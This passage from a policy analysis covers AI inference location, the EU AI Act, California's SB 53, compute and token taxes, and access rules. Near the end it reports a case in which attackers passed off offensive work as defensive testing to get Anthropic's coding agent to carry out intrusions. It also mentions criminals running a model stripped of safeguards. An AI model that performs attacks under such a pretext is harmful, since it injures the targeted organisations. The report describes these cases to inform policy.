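Ordinary commercial inference often fails the last two tests. In Lokshin's model, the extra cost of finance for a local operator in a developing country equals about 11% of October's chip rent, so moving there would save money only if complying with the rules at home cost more than that. An American cloud company could avoid much of this cost, but its customers would still have to trust the host country. Weak regulation could even put them off, as Kyrgyzstan's trouble attracting investment suggests.

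Companies use foreign servers to get around rules when the benefit is large enough. The Chinese companies that rented advanced chips in Southeast Asia did so because they couldn't otherwise get them, not to save 10%. American data-centre builders also favour states that grant permits quickly, so havens from planning and environmental rules are a realistic concern.

Distrust doesn't deter a buyer who wants a badly governed host. Suppose a criminal group wants to run Kimi K3 with its safeguards removed. Five megawatts, as much as Kyrgyzstan's entire data-centre capacity, could power about 3,600 chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips per copy, so that would be enough for more than 50 copies. A haven for misuse could therefore be very small. But the group might not need one, since it could rent 64 chips from a careless company in a well-governed country.

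### Laws that follow the sale, the developer or the server

Whether the EU AI Act applies depends mainly on where AI is offered. Under *Article 2*, it covers companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those companies are. It also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems at work, and foreign organisations whose systems produce output used in the EU. It exempts scientific research and systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.

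None of these tests depends on where the chips are. A developer that moves its servers from Dublin to Nairobi but keeps its European customers has the same duties as before. Renting chips in Paris probably doesn't bring a Kenyan company under the Act if it serves only people in Kenya.

California's SB 53 places its obligations on developers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer, which is one that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year together with its affiliates, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

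These definitions don't mention the location of servers or customers. A San Francisco developer that runs its model in Malaysia for customers in Brazil still has to publish its plan. A company that only hosts someone else's model isn't a frontier developer, because it didn't train the model, so Amazon doesn't take on these duties by offering Kimi K3 on Bedrock. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as aimed at a select group of developers with the most advanced models, which helps explain why it leaves hosts out.

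Environmental permits, grid rules and Brazil's requirement to reserve 10% of capacity for the domestic market depend on where the server is, so a company can avoid them by building elsewhere.

### A model served from a country with no AI law

Suppose a developer trains a language model in a country with no AI law, runs it there on its own chips, and sells access to a software company in Lyon. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains how the EU's rules would apply:

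- **Is it a general-purpose model?** Normally yes, if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ operations.
- **Is it on the EU market?** Yes. Selling access over the internet counts, just as offering a download does.
- **Who is responsible?** The developer, because it offers the model under its own name.

The developer must appoint a representative in the EU before it offers the model there. It must also document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model carries systemic risk. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

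Now suppose the developer sells only to a company in Nairobi, which builds the model into an app and sells the app in France. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), the model is on the EU market once the app is. The developer is still responsible for the model unless it has clearly ruled out use in the EU, including use inside other companies' products. If it has, the Nairobi company becomes responsible. It didn't train the model and may know little about the training data, so it would need the developer's help or a different model.

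The Nairobi company might also keep the app to itself and use it to rank job applicants for a client in Paris. The Act applies even though the company hasn't sold the app in the EU, because the client uses the output there. The answer is less clear if the client is in Nairobi and later forwards the ranking to a Paris office. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024) points out that the Act's introductory text refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article itself covers output that "is used" there, whether or not anyone intended it. Courts use the introductory text to interpret an article but not to replace it, so the broader reading seems stronger. But it could make a company responsible for a use it didn't know about.

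The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on all these questions.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The higher amount is the limit, so a developer with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million.

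According to the European Commission, its AI Office, which applies these rules, prefers to start with informal talks. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that if a company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. In the most extreme case, it can require the company to withdraw the model. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

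Collecting a fine from the developer in this example could be hard if it has no staff or property in Europe. The Commission would have more influence if the developer had many European customers to lose, or sold its model through a cloud company with offices in the EU. It would have less over a developer that publishes a free open-source model. Such a developer may not need a European representative, provided the model doesn't carry systemic risk. A law that follows the market already covers small companies abroad, so its main weakness is that it is hard to enforce against them.

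Under SB 53, by contrast, the developer would meet the definition of a frontier developer if its training run exceeded 10²⁶ operations, even though its servers were abroad. California would still need legal power over the company to impose a penalty, which is easy to establish for a company based in San Francisco and much harder for one with no connection to the state.

### Measures that act on price

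#### Taxes on compute or tokens

A country can tax the chips inside its borders or the tokens its residents buy. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give one reason to want this revenue. If AI shifts income from workers to companies, a country that hosts none of those companies could lose much of its tax base.

A tax on chips is charged where the server is located. A 10% tax on October's rent would add $0.27 per chip-hour, nearly three times the gap between cheap and expensive electricity in the earlier example. Batch work could move to avoid the tax, but it would have fewer places to go if several countries agreed on the same rate. This is the reasoning behind the coalition's proposed tax agreement.

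A tax on tokens can follow the customer, as sales taxes usually do, so moving the server doesn't avoid it. But a fixed amount per token falls hardest on cheap models. For the software company in the earlier pricing example, a tax of $1 per million tokens would cost this much each month:

1,200 million tokens × $1 per million = $1,200

That would add 7.5% to the bill for Claude Fable 5.2 but 30% to the bill for Claude Sonnet 5.5. If the company worked in Swedish, which takes more tokens, it would pay $1,584 to $2,016 in tax for the same work. A tax set as a percentage of the price would add the same proportion to the bill for any model, though Swedish customers would still pay more because their bills are higher. A company that ran an open-weight model on its own chips wouldn't pay either kind of tax, because it wouldn't buy any tokens.

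#### Public compute

Governments can pay for compute and offer it cheaply to researchers, small companies or public services. California's SB 53 includes a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a consortium would design the cluster and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, but only if the state provided the money.

Public projects can be slow. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its planned AI "gigafactories". Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote a year later that construction hadn't begun on any of them. In the same period, OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, went from receiving its first chips to running about 100,000.

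A government that only wants to make AI cheaper may do better to buy tokens than to run its own copy of a model. Renting the minimum 64 chips for Kimi K3 costs about $128,000 a month, while an organisation that uses as much as the software company would pay Moonshot $6,000 a month. The government would need about 21 such organisations before its own copy was cheaper, even if it paid nothing for staff and one copy could serve them all. Its own copy would be safer from a foreign shutdown, which may justify the extra cost for a hospital or a power company.

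#### Equal-price rules

A government could forbid providers to charge more for pinned inference. The EU did something similar for mobile phones in 2017, when it ended most roaming charges within the bloc.

If 10% of usage were pinned, a provider could replace the revenue from the 10% premium by raising every price by 1%. If half were pinned, the increase would have to be 5%. More customers would probably pin their requests once it cost nothing extra, which would leave the provider less able to share chips between regions. It might respond by offering fewer regions. The rule also wouldn't help customers in most of Africa and Latin America, where Anthropic lists no regional option at any price.

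Requiring the same price in every country could do more harm. If OpenAI had to charge the same for ChatGPT Go everywhere, it would probably choose a price above the current Indian one, and some Indian customers could no longer afford it.

#### Trade remedies

When a government subsidises exports, the importing country can sometimes add a duty to cancel the advantage. World Trade Organization rules allow this for goods, but member countries haven't agreed on an equivalent for services such as inference.

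Even with such a rule, officials would have to decide where a token comes from. A Chinese developer may have trained the model, an American company may run it in Malaysia, and global routing may send the next request to Japan. Customers often can't tell where their requests run.

They would also have to measure the subsidy. Free electricity would lower the cost of a token by less than 4% in Kingsley's model, so a duty to offset it would be small. India's tax holiday could be worth more than half a billion dollars to a 100-megawatt site, or roughly 5% of the value of such a site in the United States. Investors, rather than a government, may be subsidizing some of the lowest prices for Kimi K3, and an anti-subsidy duty wouldn't apply to those prices.

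### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Depends on | What it can achieve | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety law for the market, such as the EU AI Act | Customer's location | Gives foreign sellers the same duties as local ones | Some sellers may leave the market |
| Safety law for developers, such as SB 53 | Who trained the model | Covers a model wherever it runs | Leaves out companies that only host models |
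| Customer and ownership checks | Customer and its owner | Keep chosen groups from using a model or renting chips | Block some harmless customers |
| Standards for host places | Server | Limit pollution and improve security | Builders may go elsewhere |
| Access guarantees | Customer's country | Protect users from a sudden shutdown | May tie a country to one supplier's foreign policy |
| Easier chip access for allies | Server and its owner | Concentrates compute in trusted countries | Raises costs for countries left out |
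| Tax on chips | Server | Raises money for host countries | Movable work leaves |
| Tax on tokens | Customer's location and number of tokens | Raises money for countries that import AI | A fixed rate penalises cheap models and some languages |
| Public compute | Customer and server | Gives chosen users cheap or secure capacity | Costs public money, and chips may sit idle |
| Equal-price rule | Price | Removes the penalty for pinning | Raises other prices or reduces the choice of regions |
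| Duty on subsidised inference | Price and server | Offsets a foreign subsidy | Makes AI dearer for the importing country's own users |

Some of these policies conflict. A country that taxes chips and also wants to attract data centres has to make up for the tax in some other way, such as faster permits. A duty on subsidised tokens won't help a government that wants cheap AI for its schools.

### What the disagreement turns on

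#### Will cost gaps widen?

If inference became far cheaper in some countries than in others, more of it would move there, and rules tied to the server's location would be easier to escape. Electricity is the cost that differs most visibly between countries, but its share of the total would have to grow a lot to create such a gap. In Kingsley's model, halving the cost of chips, buildings and networks would raise electricity's share from 3.7% to only about 6.5%.

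Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that the price of chips and their energy use, per unit of computation, are falling at roughly the same rate, though they are very unsure of this. If so, electricity's share of the cost of computation should stay about the same.

Government policy could widen regional price gaps faster than technology does. Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of compute, so a tariff that made hardware 10% more expensive in one country would raise the cost of compute there by about 9%. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also expect growth in services that need quick answers, such as industrial robots and live translation. These services can't use distant data centres, so demand for them could raise prices wherever nearby chips are scarce.

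#### Can providers know their users?

Rules about customers work only if providers can identify those customers. Anthropic couldn't check nationality fast enough in June 2026, and Chinese companies reportedly accessed Claude through overseas entities despite the ownership rule.

The evidence from a 2025 espionage case is more mixed. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. The group told the model that the task was defensive security testing, and the model carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so its location limits evidently didn't keep the group out. Anthropic detected the campaign from the accounts' activity, but a small number of the break-ins succeeded.

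Providers have a better chance of identifying large customers. A company that rents enough H100s to reach the American threshold spends about $1.5 million a month, so a careful provider can afford to investigate its owners. It can't afford to investigate a $20 subscriber as thoroughly. Even if identity checks remain unreliable for the public, they could work for chip rental and for models with a few hundred approved users.

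#### Do limits push users to open-weight models?

If customers who lose access to a closed model switch to an open-weight one, access limits achieve less, and the companies that obey them may lose business. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of how well models can exploit real software flaws. The previous best open-weight model scored 24%, but Kimi K3 was still well behind the best closed models. Switching is therefore easier for everyday work than for advanced cyberattacks, though it is getting easier for both.

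Price alone gives customers less reason to switch. Bought from Moonshot, Kimi K3 costs 50% more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 but less than Claude Opus 5.5. Some other hosts charge less for Kimi K3 than Moonshot does.

The June shutdown was a poor test of substitution because most customers could still use Anthropic's older models. The ownership rule is a better test because it excluded whole companies from every Claude model for more than a year. Ant Group and ByteDance both had access to Chinese models, including some of their own, but according to the reports they still reached Claude through other countries. That suggests they didn't consider the alternatives equal to Claude for everything they wanted to do. The reports don't cover companies that switched from Claude to other models. Usage records from hosts of open-weight models, from before and after the rule, would give a better idea of how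 many did.
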